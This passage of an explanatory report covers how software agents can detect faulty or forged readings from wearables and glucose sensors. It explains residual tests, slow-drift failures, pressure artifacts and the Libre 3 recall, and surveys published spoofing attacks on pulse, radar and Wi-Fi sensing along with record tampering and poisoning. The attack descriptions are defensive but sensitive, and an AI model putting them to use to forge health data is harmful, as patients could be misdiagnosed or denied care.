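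These limits are easy to apply and work on data from any brand, but they catch only extreme errors. A watch reading of 90 beats per minute passes even when the heart is beating at 150, and so does a forged value within the normal range.

Narrowing the limits to the wearer's usual range would catch more errors but also reject many real emergencies, because a fever, a dangerous heart rhythm and a severe glucose low all produce unusual values. An agent can repeat a measurement because the value is unusual, but shouldn't discard the value for that reason alone.

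### A second sensor

Comparing two sensors gives the software evidence from outside the suspect device. The input is two readings of the same quantity at about the same time, and the output is their difference. Suppose each of two glucose sensors has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The standard deviation of the difference is then

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 mg/dL

With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, a single comparison flags only differences above about 42 mg/dL. Averaging the difference over several hours reveals smaller biases.

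A difference between two sensors' readings does not show which sensor is wrong. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests keeping a running health score for each sensor and preferring the one with the better score. In its example, rain makes a camera's measurements sometimes fail a consistency test while the radar's stay normal. A home system could score a watch and a chest strap the same way if the wearer uses both.

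Sensors with the same weakness can give the same wrong value. Colobatiu and colleagues list paracetamol, high-dose vitamin C and salicylic acid among the substances that can interfere with electrochemical glucose sensors. Two such sensors on the same person could both give wrong readings after that person takes one tablet.

A finger-stick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood, is more independent because pressure on the CGM or a manufacturing fault in it can't affect the result. But *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* gives a typical error of 10% to 30% for common bedside blood meters, or 12 to 36 mg/dL at 120 mg/dL. Comparing the two readings also works best while glucose is steady, because CGM readings lag behind blood glucose.

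### Prediction and residual

A model-based check replaces the second sensor with a prediction. The prediction often comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a quantity, predicts the next reading and then uses that reading to correct the estimate. The difference between reading and prediction is the residual:

residual = reading − prediction

The software divides the residual by its expected spread, which covers both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor:

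z = residual ÷ standard deviation

It raises an alarm when z is further from zero than a chosen threshold, such as 3. Suppose the model predicts a glucose of 120 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 10, and the sensor reads 60:

z = (60 − 120) ÷ 10 = −6

The reading is six standard deviations from the prediction, so the check flags it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses the squared version of this test, which can also check several measurements at once. Here, the squared test would compare 36 with a threshold of 9.

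The threshold determines how many false alarms a healthy sensor causes. If residuals follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them lie beyond 3 standard deviations. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a threshold of 3 would cause about 0.8 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 4 would cut this to about one in 55 days, but the check would then miss any bad reading within 40 mg/dL of the prediction.

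A large residual shows only that the reading and the model disagree. The wearer may have eaten something without logging it, or the tube that carries insulin into the skin may have failed. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* (Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) uses glucose data to detect such tube failures. An agent that attributes every large residual to sensor error could therefore ignore a real rise in glucose caused by missing insulin.

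Models that include insulin and meals can be good at detecting glucose sensor faults. *Real-Time Model-Based Fault Detection of Continuous Glucose Sensor Measurements* (2017) describes one that combines a Kalman filter with statistical monitoring and a classifier that identifies the type of fault. In data from 51 people, it detected 155 of 184 sensor failures (84.2%), after 2.8 minutes on average. But it requires a record of what the person has eaten, and most people with a CGM don't keep a complete one.

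### Why a slow drift passes the same test

Now suppose that true glucose stays at 120 mg/dL while the sensor's readings fall by 1 mg/dL every five minutes. A simple filter predicts that the next reading will equal its current estimate. After each reading, it moves the estimate halfway towards the new value. The prediction soon trails the sensor by a constant 2 mg/dL:

z = −2 ÷ 10 = −0.2

After five hours the sensor reads 60 and the filter has predicted 62. The error is the same 60 mg/dL as in the sudden case, but no reading came close to the alarm threshold. Each correction moved the model towards the faulty readings, so it was no longer an independent check.

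Averaging residuals helps only a little here. If they are independent, the average of 60 residuals has a standard deviation of about 1.3 mg/dL, so an average of −2 mg/dL is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Reaching 3 standard deviations would take 225 readings, or almost 19 hours.

Even a sudden fault becomes harder to detect if the filter accepts the first bad reading. With the same halfway correction, a sensor that drops to 60 and stays there has a z of −6, then −3, then −1.5. Rejecting the first reading prevents this, but a filter that keeps rejecting readings could also miss a true fall in glucose.

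Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, measured the problem in 5,000 simulated runs of an abstract system. They compared tests that add up squared Kalman residuals over different numbers of readings with a test based on a model that readings do not correct. They set the false-alarm rate of every test at about 1%. The table gives the share of faulty readings that each test flagged:

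| Test | Sudden, lasting shift | Slow drift | Fast oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman residuals, about 10 readings | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Kalman residuals, about 100 readings | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| Kalman residuals, about 2,000 readings | 75.0% | 36.6% | 85.2% |
| Uncorrected model | 79.6% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| Uncorrected model with a filter matched to the fault | 92.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

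The short Kalman test flagged a lasting shift at once, but its signal faded within a few readings, which explains the 2.1%. The uncorrected model did much better on drift because its predictions did not follow the faulty sensor. However, it was slow, and with the added filter it took almost 1,200 readings on average to raise its first alarm about a drift. At the rate a CGM takes readings, that would be about four days, but this is only a rough guide because the simulated system has nothing to do with glucose.

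Zhou and Zhu assumed a perfect model, but no one has one for the human body. To predict glucose for five hours without using sensor readings, software would need to know every meal, every insulin dose and the person's current response to insulin, which changes during the day. The prediction would soon become too uncertain to show that a sensor was drifting.

Engineers have similar trouble with sensors in spacecraft and robots. In *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025), a test on single residuals (the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction) caught a brief spike but did poorly on intermittent dropouts, while a test on a sequence of residuals caught a persistent fault. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends testing single residuals for gross errors and a moving average of them for slow deterioration. It also suggests adding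 the sensor's bias to the model as an unknown for the filter to estimate.

That last remedy needs extra information. In the simplest case,

reading = true glucose + bias

A glucose reading of 60 could come from either a true glucose of 60 with no sensor bias or a true glucose of 120 with a bias of −60. Software can't distinguish the two without another measurement or information about how glucose should be behaving. *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* describes a dangerous case in which drift makes the CGM reading look constant while blood glucose is falling.

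### False lows from pressure on the sensor

Someone who sleeps on a glucose sensor can make it read too low, because pressure changes how glucose and oxygen reach it. The reading climbs again when the person rolls over. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) explains that the fall can make an insulin controller stop insulin unnecessarily, and the rise can look like a meal and make it deliver too much. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child whose pump repeatedly cut insulin after such false lows, and whose glucose was often high afterward.

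Bequette and colleagues also describe a detector that Baysal and colleagues built for overnight use. It looks for glucose readings that fall faster than the body should allow, and uses a Kalman filter to predict glucose every minute between the sensor's five-minute readings. It does not need a record of meals or insulin. In 1,125 nights of data from people at home, it caught 88.34% of the false lows.

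That result depends on how Baysal and colleagues identified the true faults. An engineer looked through the glucose traces and marked the stretches that seemed to come from pressure. If both the engineer and the detector overlooked a false low because it looked natural, it would not count as a miss. Baysal and colleagues also tried 178 settings, and found that catching more faults meant accepting more false detections.

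Idi, Manzoni and colleagues had a stronger reference in *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. They used 72 traces of about 10 days each from 36 adults who wore two glucose sensors at once. If only one sensor's reading dropped and quickly recovered, pressure was the likely cause. Three people labelled the traces and settled disagreements in meetings with three senior colleagues. The detector itself used only one sensor's data.

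Idi and colleagues computed five features for each moment, such as how far a reading lies below its neighbours and whether a steep fall precedes a steep rise. They fed these to an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that learns without labelled examples. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, and fewer splits give a higher anomaly score.

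On real data, the detector caught 55% of the false lows and raised about 3 false alarms every 10 days. The traces contained about 3.3 false lows every 10 days, so the detector would catch about 1.8 of them, and fewer than four in ten of its alarms would be true. Idi and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same data, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

Results also varied from person to person. The median catch rate was 76%, but in an eighth of cases it was below 30%. In simulated data, where the exact size of each fault is known, the detector tended to miss smaller and more gradual faults. The missed faults had a median depth of 28.5 mg/dL, compared with 43.7 mg/dL for those it caught. The stretches that caused false alarms looked very much like real pressure faults.

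An agent could not use this method to decide what to do right now, because the features require readings taken after the one being checked, in one case 30 minutes later. The method suits a weekly review, in which an agent removes false lows before it advises on treatment, though it would leave almost half of them in the record.

Good results in a simulator may not carry over to people. Isolation Forest caught 74% of simulated faults with 0.17 false alarms a day, but 55% with 0.29 false alarms a day in real traces. *Regularized Denoising Method for Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Artifacts* (Idi, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the expected smoothness of glucose to find faults. Its catch rate was similar in simulated and real data (61.5% and 57.3%), but false alarms rose from 0.24 to 1.15 a day, probably because real glucose is more irregular than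 simulated glucose.

### A warning system for wrong heart rates

Many agents receive a heart rate but not the light signal it was calculated from. *Towards a Real-Time Warning System for Detecting Inaccuracies in Photoplethysmography-Based Heart Rate* (Islambouli, Sareban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors could be detected from the heart rate alone. Thirty-two people with an average age of 59 wore optical sensors and a medical ECG recorder for 24 hours. A small neural network took the last 10 seconds of optical heart rates, one per second, and estimated how far the current value was from the ECG heart rate. The system would then show the wearer a green, yellow or orange label.

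Islambouli and colleagues trained the network on the first 25 people and tested it on the other seven. They report that it detected more than 80% of inaccurate readings, but the formula they give for accuracy measures something else:

accuracy = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were correct. With a threshold of 20 beats per minute, it was 85.9% for a Polar armband and 84.2% for a Garmin watch. With a threshold of 10, it fell to 60.2% and 57.7%. This measure doesn't count the bad readings the system missed, so a system that gave only one warning all day would score 100% if that warning was correct.

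The reported 100% for errors above 34 beats per minute may rest on very few warnings. As the threshold rose from 30 to 33, the Polar result fell from 91.67% to 90%, 83.33% and then 75%, which match 11 out of 12, 9 out of 10, 5 out of 6 and 3 out of 4. If the counts were that small, the study suggests that heart-rate patterns carry some information about errors, but an agent couldn't yet rely on a green label.

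The method can also miss a sensor that steadily reports 85 when the true rate is 120, because the 10-second pattern may look ordinary. Adding accelerometer data, which Islambouli and colleagues suggest for future work, would help when movement causes the error.

### A persistent bias in FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors

Some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors had a far more dangerous fault of this kind. The manufacturer, Abbott (2025), announced on 24 November that internal testing had found some sensors could give falsely low readings. It traced the problem to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line were in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used.

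Falsely low readings over a long period can lead people to eat extra carbohydrate or skip insulin, which raises their true glucose further. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the issue by 14 November 2025. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. In February, the agency gave the recall its most serious classification.

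These counts do not show how often a faulty sensor injured someone. The sensors did not necessarily cause every injury "associated" with them. Dividing Abbott's November total by the 3 million sensors would also be wrong, because the total is worldwide and the 3 million covers only the United States. The total included 57 US injuries and no US deaths.

Software could miss a glucose sensor that reads 30% too low from the start. A true glucose of 180 mg/dL would appear as 126, and a true 120 would appear as 84. The readings would still rise after meals and fall after insulin, only with smaller swings, and their values and rates of change would remain plausible. A Kalman filter that starts from the first reading would miss the error because there is no jump to detect. A detector for pressure faults would miss it too, because it checks for a sharp fall and recovery.

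The user's history could help reveal a fault. If previous sensors showed an average glucose of 150, the faulty one would show about 105 as long as the person's habits stayed the same. If daily averages normally have a standard deviation of 15, a three-day average of 105 would be about five standard errors below the usual level, enough to justify a finger-stick test. But a new medicine or a stricter diet could produce the same change, and three days is a long time for an agent to act on wrong readings.

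An insulin pump could hide even this clue, because it adjusts insulin to bring the reading towards a target. If the target were 110 and the sensor read 30% low, the display would settle near 110 while true glucose was about 157. The average on the screen would look normal, but the person would appear to need less insulin for no clear reason. An agent with access to the pump's records could look for that drop at every sensor change. This check is inferred from how the pump adjusts insulin and would need testing, since exercise, illness and weight loss also change insulin needs.

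One finger-stick could have exposed a bias of this size. A blood value near 157 mg/dL and a sensor value of 110 differ by 47 mg/dL, and a similar result on a second test would make a chance error unlikely. Abbott and the FDA tell users to take a blood reading when the sensor does not match their symptoms or expectations. That advice depends on the user suspecting a problem, and someone with moderately high glucose may feel nothing unusual. An agent could request a finger-stick a day after each new sensor is applied, even if nothing looks wrong.

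Ketone readings, another independent signal, may become more common. Ketones are acids that build up when the body burns fat because it lacks insulin. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, a wearable sensor that measures both ketones and glucose. High ketones with an apparently low glucose reading could prompt a blood test in someone who has been skipping insulin. But the combination would not prove that the glucose sensor was wrong, because fasting can also cause it.

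Some checks need data from many users. A manufacturer can compare average readings from different production lines, and a defect that lowered every sensor's readings by 30% would stand out. A rare defect is harder to find. Suppose average glucose varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, and one sensor in 50 reads 45 mg/dL too low. The average for the whole line falls by only 0.9 mg/dL, about twice the standard error of 0.4 mg/dL for 10,000 sensors, and a drop that small could have many other explanations. Comparing each person's sensor readings with their own finger-stick values would reveal more, because it removes the variation between people.

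Once Abbott had identified the affected line, an agent that reads a sensor's serial number from the app could check it against the recall list and stop using the sensor if it was listed, without any statistical analysis. This would have worked from late November 2025, too late for the roughly 1.5 million US sensors that had already been used or had expired.

Abbott had earlier corrected a defect that caused the opposite error. In July 2024, it warned that some Libre 3 sensors from three lots could read too high, which could lead people to take insulin they didn't need (Abbott, 2024). Internal testing also found this defect, which checking only for suspiciously low readings would have missed.

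### New devices and new software

A reading can also change because the user has replaced the device or the manufacturer has changed the software that calculates it. *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* (Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues, 2025) compared records from 253 adults in Canada for the seven days before and after they installed a new major version of the watch's software. As a control, it compared two earlier weeks in which nothing had changed.

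Daily exercise minutes rose 13% when people moved from watchOS 7 to 8 and fell 9% when they moved from 8 to 9. The control weeks showed no significant change for either update, so the software is the likely cause. Minutes also fell 8% with the move from watchOS 6 to 7, but activity had risen 10% during the control period, so some of that fall may be a return to normal.

An agent could easily mistake a shift caused by a software update for a change in behaviour. After the watchOS 8 update, average recorded exercise rose by 5.5 minutes a day, and a coaching agent might have congratulated users on progress they hadn't made.

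One person's record would rarely reveal the true cause. If someone's daily exercise varies with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of

20 × √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 10.7 minutes

A 5.5-minute shift is too small to see in that variation. Sturrock and colleagues could detect it because 166 people made the same change and the researchers lined up their records by update date.

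The version record is the better check for a single user. Apple's health database stores the software version and watch model with each heart-rate measurement, and Sturrock and colleagues used those fields to find the updates. An agent can read the same fields, mark the date of a change, and avoid comparing readings from before and after it as if they came from the same instrument. It can also identify people who switch between watches. In the study, 25 participants switched so often that they accounted for most of the excluded hardware changes.

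Sturrock and colleagues found no average change after people switched watches, but this offers limited reassurance because they had only 97 suitable switches and had to pool every combination of old and new model. An increase with one model could have cancelled out a decrease with another.

Version fields don't record every algorithm change. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients* reports that manufacturers often update algorithms without telling users, and *Factors Affecting the Quality of Person-Generated Wearable Device Data and Associated Challenges* says it is difficult to know whether or when a company has done so. If the company calculates sleep or activity figures on its own servers, a new algorithm may not change the version number on the watch. An agent then has to look for shifts in many users' data on the same date,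 which again requires pooled data.

A software update also weakens the evidence that a device is accurate. *Version Reporting and Assessment Approaches* argues that validation results do not automatically carry over after an update and recommends testing devices at their current version. An agent that stores an error range for a watch should therefore also store the software version that the validation study tested. If the watch now runs a different version, the old range is only a starting estimate.

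Users routinely replace glucose sensors, and each new sensor can have its own bias. If the system allows two sensors to run at once, the user can put on the new one a few hours before the old one expires, and the agent can compare their readings after the warm-up period. If the new sensor reads 40 mg/dL lower for several hours, a finger-stick can show which sensor is wrong. This comparison could have revealed the false lows from a Libre 3 sensor from the faulty line on the first day, as long as the old sensor did not have the same defect.

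## Forged readings and how they are resisted

The checks described so far can catch many sensor faults because faults often produce strange data. But a forger can choose a false reading that looks ordinary, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Nearly all the evidence on forgery comes from researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what is possible but not how common forgery is.

### Where a forgery enters and who makes it

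A forger can interfere at any point on a reading's path from the body to the stored record, but each point requires different access:

| Point of entry | What the forger does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The body or the room | Presents a false pulse, breath or movement to an intact sensor | A short time near the sensor |
| The sensor hardware | Changes data inside the device before it sends them | The device itself and some tools |
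| The wireless link | Sends false or altered messages to the receiver | Radio range |
| The app or stored record | Alters records or submits invented ones | The account, app or server, possibly from far away |

Users who want a reward have the easiest access, because they own the device and can take as long as they like. *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving* (Fereidooni, Classen et al., 2017) lists insurers that give discounts for recorded exercise, websites that pay active users, and platforms where players bet on reaching activity goals. *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) adds false alibis and larger injury payments as motives.

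Someone nearby has less time with the device but can reach it while it charges or its owner sleeps. Wang and colleagues describe clinic staff who fake a heart problem to sell unneeded tests, and relatives or carers who hide a real one. A remote intruder can't touch the sensor and has to forge readings through the link, the app or the stored record.

### False signals at the body

Wang and colleagues built a device around a small liquid-crystal panel that darkens under voltage. When placed in front of a PPG sensor, the panel varies how much of the sensor's own light returns, much as pulsing blood does. Most PPG sensors subtract room light from their signal, which weakens an attack with an outside lamp but doesn't remove changes in the sensor's own light.

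In the laboratory, researchers used three commercial sensors and pulse recordings from 36 people. They made an atrial fibrillation detector give the answer they wanted in up to 96.7% of attempts. They also fooled systems that recognise people by their pulse, successfully imitating 91.2% of individuals within ten tries, though a single try worked only about 60% of the time.

The panel also produced false readings on two smartwatches, a phone, a medical pulse oximeter and two heart apps. Its overall success rate was 90% for heart rate and 80% for heart-rate variability and atrial fibrillation. A Huawei watch stored both a false warning of atrial fibrillation and a false normal result. The panel could not fake blood oxygen readings, because that requires separate control of red and infrared light.

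DeFusco, in *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs*, reports that researchers at Yeshiva University and three other universities used a wearable device to deceive a contactless millimetre-wave radar that tracks chest movement. The small device vibrated under the attacker's clothing, reproducing another person's recorded chest movements and correcting for the attacker's own breathing.

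In experiments with eight participants over six months, the imitation succeeded more than 80% of the time. DeFusco mentions that it could make a sick patient look healthy or set off false alarms. But the 80% figure covers several test scenarios, with no separate figure for either aim.

Wi-Fi can also reveal breathing and movement, because a person changes how radio waves travel between two devices. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used a programmable reflector to replay the radio pattern of someone breathing 10 times a minute. Three published breathing estimators then reported 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute.

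The reflector was less successful at faking activities such as walking or clapping. The classifier correctly identified 92% of genuine recordings. It assigned 58% of the forgeries to the intended activity, compared with 20% expected by chance, when the attacker had an eavesdropping antenna in the victim's room. The share fell to 34% when the attacker had to prepare in a copy of the room. The attack also requires a recording to replay, an opportunity to install the reflector, and surroundings that stay still.

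Cameras that estimate pulse from skin colour have a similar weakness. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021), Speth, Vance and colleagues shone a small coloured light on four people's faces to create a false pulse. Their main estimator gave a rate closer to the attacker's target than to the true rate 29.8% of the time, and two other estimators did so 5.9% and 93.0% of the time. One of the four target rates was 300 beats per minute, outside the normal human range, which partly explains the failed attacks.

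Yet the light raised the main estimator's average error from 0.06 to 26.9 beats per minute, so spoiling a reading was much easier than choosing its value. Digital changes to the video reached the target far more reliably, with success rates of 92.9% to 99.9%, but the attacker needed access to the estimator's internal settings and, in most versions, to the video itself.

### Why a good copy passes the usual checks

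Earlier attacks on Wi-Fi sensing forged one feature that software extracts from the measurement, such as the frequency shift that a moving person causes. The rest of the measurement looked unnatural, so a defender could find the forgery by inspecting the raw data. The replay attack by Kortz and colleagues copies the measurement itself, and every feature that software calculates from it then looks genuine too. By their strictest standard, a forgery succeeds when

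difference between forged and genuine measurement ≤ δ

The limit δ comes from the sensor's own noise. If the sensor measures the same still scene twice, the two measurements differ by more than δ only 1% of the time. A forgery within that limit looks like an ordinary repeat measurement, so a later check that has only this measurement can't expose it. A noisier sensor has a larger δ and is easier to fool. A sensor that uses more antennas and a wider range of frequencies is harder to fool, because the forgery has to match across all of them at once.

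Signal-quality checks on a watch can miss a forged pulse, because it may be cleaner than a real one from a moving wrist. To detect a good forgery, the agent needs evidence that the forger did not control.

### Tests for a live body

Wang and colleagues tested one way to detect their own forgery. The panel's brightness changes in small steps, about 100 times a second, while the light from skin changes smoothly. At 500 samples a second, a classifier separated real from forged signals with 99.3% accuracy. After the noise filtering that PPG systems normally apply, accuracy fell to 81.9%, because the filter removed most of the steps. A forger with better equipment could also make the steps smaller.

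Battery life is another obstacle. In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a watch at 25 samples a second because its PPG sensor used 53% less power at that rate than at 512. Sampling 25 times a second is too slow to detect steps that come 100 times a second. A watch could switch to fast sampling for a few seconds before an important action, though neither study tried this.

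Even 99.3% accuracy would cause trouble in continuous use. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine signals and ran once a minute, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day.

Shao and colleagues outlined three more defences but tested none of them. In the first, the watch changes the colour or brightness of its light in an unpredictable order and checks whether the returning signal matches the changes. A device that replays a fixed recording can't produce a matching signal. *VoxAnchor* (2026), a study of speech authentication by radar, mentions a similar check for radar as future work. It also notes that regular signals such as heartbeats are easier to forge than the irregular vibrations of a speaking throat.

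Randomly varying the brightness of the watch's light might not be enough on its own to stop forgery with the liquid-crystal panel, because the panel dims whatever light the watch emits and would let the variations through. Randomly varying the colour looks more promising, because the panel can't control red and infrared light separately. Both conclusions are inferred from how the panel works and would need an experiment to confirm them.

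The second proposal compares the optical pulse reading with wrist motion. Each heartbeat moves the wrist slightly, and an accelerometer can sometimes detect this. If the optical sensor reports 70 beats per minute but the accelerometer detects a pulse-like rhythm of 110, the optical reading is suspect. Wang and colleagues also suggest checking motion or skin temperature, but they did not test this either. Ordinary arm movement would probably hide such small motions, so the check should work better during sleep than on a run.

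The third is a model of the user's own pulse shape. A small neural network learns to reproduce the owner's normal beats, and the watch flags any beat it reproduces badly. Shao and colleagues tested a related system that recognises the wearer. In a live trial with 20 users, it rejected every other person who put on the watch, once the sensor had warmed up. But none of them tried to imitate the owner's pulse.

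Shao and colleagues thought that copying a live pulse in several colours would probably require a custom prosthetic. The liquid-crystal study, published the same month, fooled five pulse-recognition systems with cheap parts, but it did not have to forge several colours independently. *Hiding Your Signals* (2022) describes an attack that recovers someone's pulse from a video of their face. The attack fooled user recognition 35% of the time, and an active defence cut that to 5%. Existing passive defences could make the system much worse at recognising the real user.

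Recognition systems also sometimes reject the real owner. In data from 26 volunteers, the system from Shao and colleagues wrongly rejected 11.77% of the owner's readings. At one decision every two seconds, that would be about 5,000 false rejections a day. Taking a majority vote over five decisions removed many of them in the live trial. Illness could cause more false rejections, because a model trained on healthy beats may classify a real irregular rhythm as a forgery.

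A second sensor provides stronger evidence. *PPG as a Bridge* reports a test in which a phone camera records the user's face while a wearable records PPG, and software checks whether the two pulses match. With 33 people, the software's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching pairs and on non-matching pairs) was 95.5%. The system also resisted replayed recordings, because the small variations in an old pulse don't match those in the current one. However, the study assumed that attackers could not imitate a pulse precisely, and the liquid-crystal panel was built to do that. The check also requires the user to face the phone, so it can't protect someone who has collapsed.

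### Altered records and signed data

A forger can change the record instead of imitating a body's signals. Fereidooni and colleagues found that Fitbit's server accepted unencrypted activity records for two trackers, the Flex and the One, even though newer software on these models encrypted the data. The researchers submitted an invented record of 10,000 steps and 10 kilometres, and both figures appeared in the user's profile. The method required the tracker's identification number but not the tracker itself, so an attacker could also have changed a stranger's data.

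They then altered the step count in a tracker's memory. The tracker encrypted the false number as usual, and the server accepted more than 16 million steps for one day, or about 194 a second. A plausibility limit would have caught that figure, but not the invented count of 10,000.

Fitbit told the researchers that models launched after 2015 always encrypt their communication with the server. This blocks the first method on those models but not the second, which changes the data before encryption. By 2025, Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to alter sensor data through software on mainstream products such as the Apple Watch, and cited this as a reason for attacking the sensor with light.

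A false message on the wireless link can have more direct consequences. In an automated insulin delivery (AID) system, a false glucose value could lead straight to a wrong dose. *Fit and Vulnerable* (2013), an early study of attacks on a health monitor, cites earlier work in which researchers successfully attacked a commercial system for glucose monitoring and insulin delivery.

Digital signatures protect both the link and the record. The device uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and the receiver checks that the code matches the message. If someone changes even one digit on the way, the check fails. A counter or timestamp inside the message also prevents an attacker from reusing an old reading. Fereidooni and colleagues recommend signing each message with a key derived from the tracker's own key, along with memory protection and fraud screening, but they did not test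 these measures.

A valid signature proves that a device with the right key sent the message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the reading is true. If a watch signs the message "heart rate 70 at 14:05", the signature is equally valid whether the wearer's heart was beating at 70, a panel imitated that pulse, a friend was wearing the watch, or someone had altered the watch's memory first. Readings from the faulty Libre 3 sensors could also have carried valid signatures. An agent should therefore use a signature to decide where a reading came from, and other evidence to decide whether to believe it.

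### Poisoned records

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that software learns from. An agent that compares each new reading with the user's usual range could be vulnerable to this even if the new reading is genuine. If a forger adds weeks of false high heart rates to the history, a dangerously high rate may later look normal.

*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find false activity labels in motion data, such as walking labelled as sitting. Without examples, GPT-3.5 missed several swaps between similar activities, including walking labelled as going downstairs. With three examples of each activity, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini detected every false label.

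This perfect score is weak evidence because the researchers gave the models only poisoned samples. A program that labeled every sample poisoned would also have scored 100%. The study provides no false-alarm rate, which an agent would need to know before deleting anything. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are false, and a detector finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. An agent that deleted every flagged record would lose about 50 genuine records to remove 10 false ones.

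The forgeries were also easy to detect because the false labels contradicted the real motion data. A forger who changed both to match would leave no such contradiction. The examples also have to be genuine, and an agent whose history is already poisoned may not have any reliable ones.

### Forgers who want the agent to do nothing

Some forgers want to make the agent act, such as by granting a reward, calling emergency services or giving a dose. Others want to prevent an action, like the relative who hides atrial fibrillation. A rule that stops the agent whenever data look wrong can help this second group.

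Suppose an agent calls for help only if heart rate is above 150 and the signal passes a quality check. A forger can prevent a real call just by making the signal fail the check, which is easier than causing a false call with a high reading that also looks genuine. The light attack on cameras shows how much easier disrupting a signal can be, since it greatly increased the error even though it usually missed its target.

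Similarly, in the watch tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the failed attempts to fake heart-rate variability or atrial fibrillation were blocked by a check that stops the measurement when the watch seems to be off the wrist. They counted these as failures because they wanted a particular false result, but a stopped measurement could be a success for someone who wants to prevent a warning.

Every additional test for forgery gives an attacker who wants to stop the agent from acting another way to do so. Leaving the tests out would help an attacker who wants to trigger a false action, so the agent needs a separate plan for data that fail. It could ask the user to repeat the measurement or use another device, and alert someone if good data stay missing for longer than usual. Starting with a repeat measurement also limits an attacker's ability to keep disturbing the sensor until everyone ignores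 the alerts.

When an insulin pump receives a suspicious reading, neither stopping insulin nor continuing to deliver it is always safe. If the pump stopped all insulin whenever a reading looked forged, an attacker could withhold treatment by disturbing the signal. If it accepted every reading, a falsely high glucose reading could make it deliver too much insulin.

A relative or carer with access to the watch may be forging the readings, and may also be the only person the agent alerts when the data stop. A second emergency contact outside the household would make it harder for one person to both disable the sensor and dismiss the warning.

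## How language-model agents interpret wearable records

A language model usually receives a sensor reading as a number in a table and has to work out what it means for one person, often from hundreds of days of other numbers. Several studies from 2026 measure how well models read such records, but hardly test whether a model notices when the record is wrong.

### From stored summaries to a reply

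In most agents, software stores the readings as daily summaries, retrieves those relevant to the user's question, and calculates something from them, such as an average or a trend. The language model then interprets the result and writes a reply. Older systems calculated statistics before the user asked a question. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes two, Health-LLM and PH-LLM, that gave the model the same set of statistics whatever the user asked. In newer agents, such as Xu and Heydari's Fitbit prototype, the model reads the question first and then writes code or calls a function to do the calculation.

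*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the model's input. Each line covers one day, with entries such as 6,120 steps, a resting heart rate of 61.0, 6.80 hours of sleep and a heart-rate variability of 42.0. The 16 daily measures do not include which watch took the readings, how long the person wore it or how far off each value might be.

Suppose a loose strap makes a watch's signal-quality check reject half a night of data. The watch calculates a resting heart rate from the other half, and the daily summary stores 61.0, just as it would after a full night of good data. Some databases, such as Apple's, also keep the watch model and software version, but a query for only dates and values doesn't return them.

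The calculation can hide gaps too. The Python library pandas, which many programs use for tables, skips missing values by default when it averages. If resting heart rate varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 4 beats per minute, the standard error of the average depends on how many nights have data:

28 nights: 4 ÷ √28 ≈ 0.8

6 nights: 4 ÷ √6 ≈ 1.6

The code prints a single number in both cases, so the model can't tell that one average is twice as uncertain as the other.

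Next, the model compares the number with a standard. Lee and colleagues supply percentiles from a large group of users for five of the measures. These show how someone compares with other people, but they don't measure the watch's error. If the stored VO2 max is 35, the limits of agreement from the Pixel Watch trial mean the true value could be anywhere from about 23 to 48, which covers both poor and good fitness for many adults. If the model receives only "35", nothing in its input indicates that calling the user unfit could be wrong.

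A system can measure signal quality without passing the result to the model that makes the judgement. VitalAgent, built by Zhu and colleagues, stores a quality score for each stretch of heart data but leaves it out of the prompt for the model that judges alerts. That prompt lists heart rate, rhythm, the length of any irregular episode, the share of the past five minutes with a heart rate above 100, and the number of heart-rate samples in those five minutes. The sample count gives the model some idea of how much data it has. Zhu and colleagues also tell the model that the rhythm detector's scores are not calibrated measures of confidence, a warning that most pipelines leave out.

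An agent could pass on each value with its error range, device and number of valid nights in a few extra words. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model would make good use of this information.

### Ten years of Apple Watch data and a failing grade

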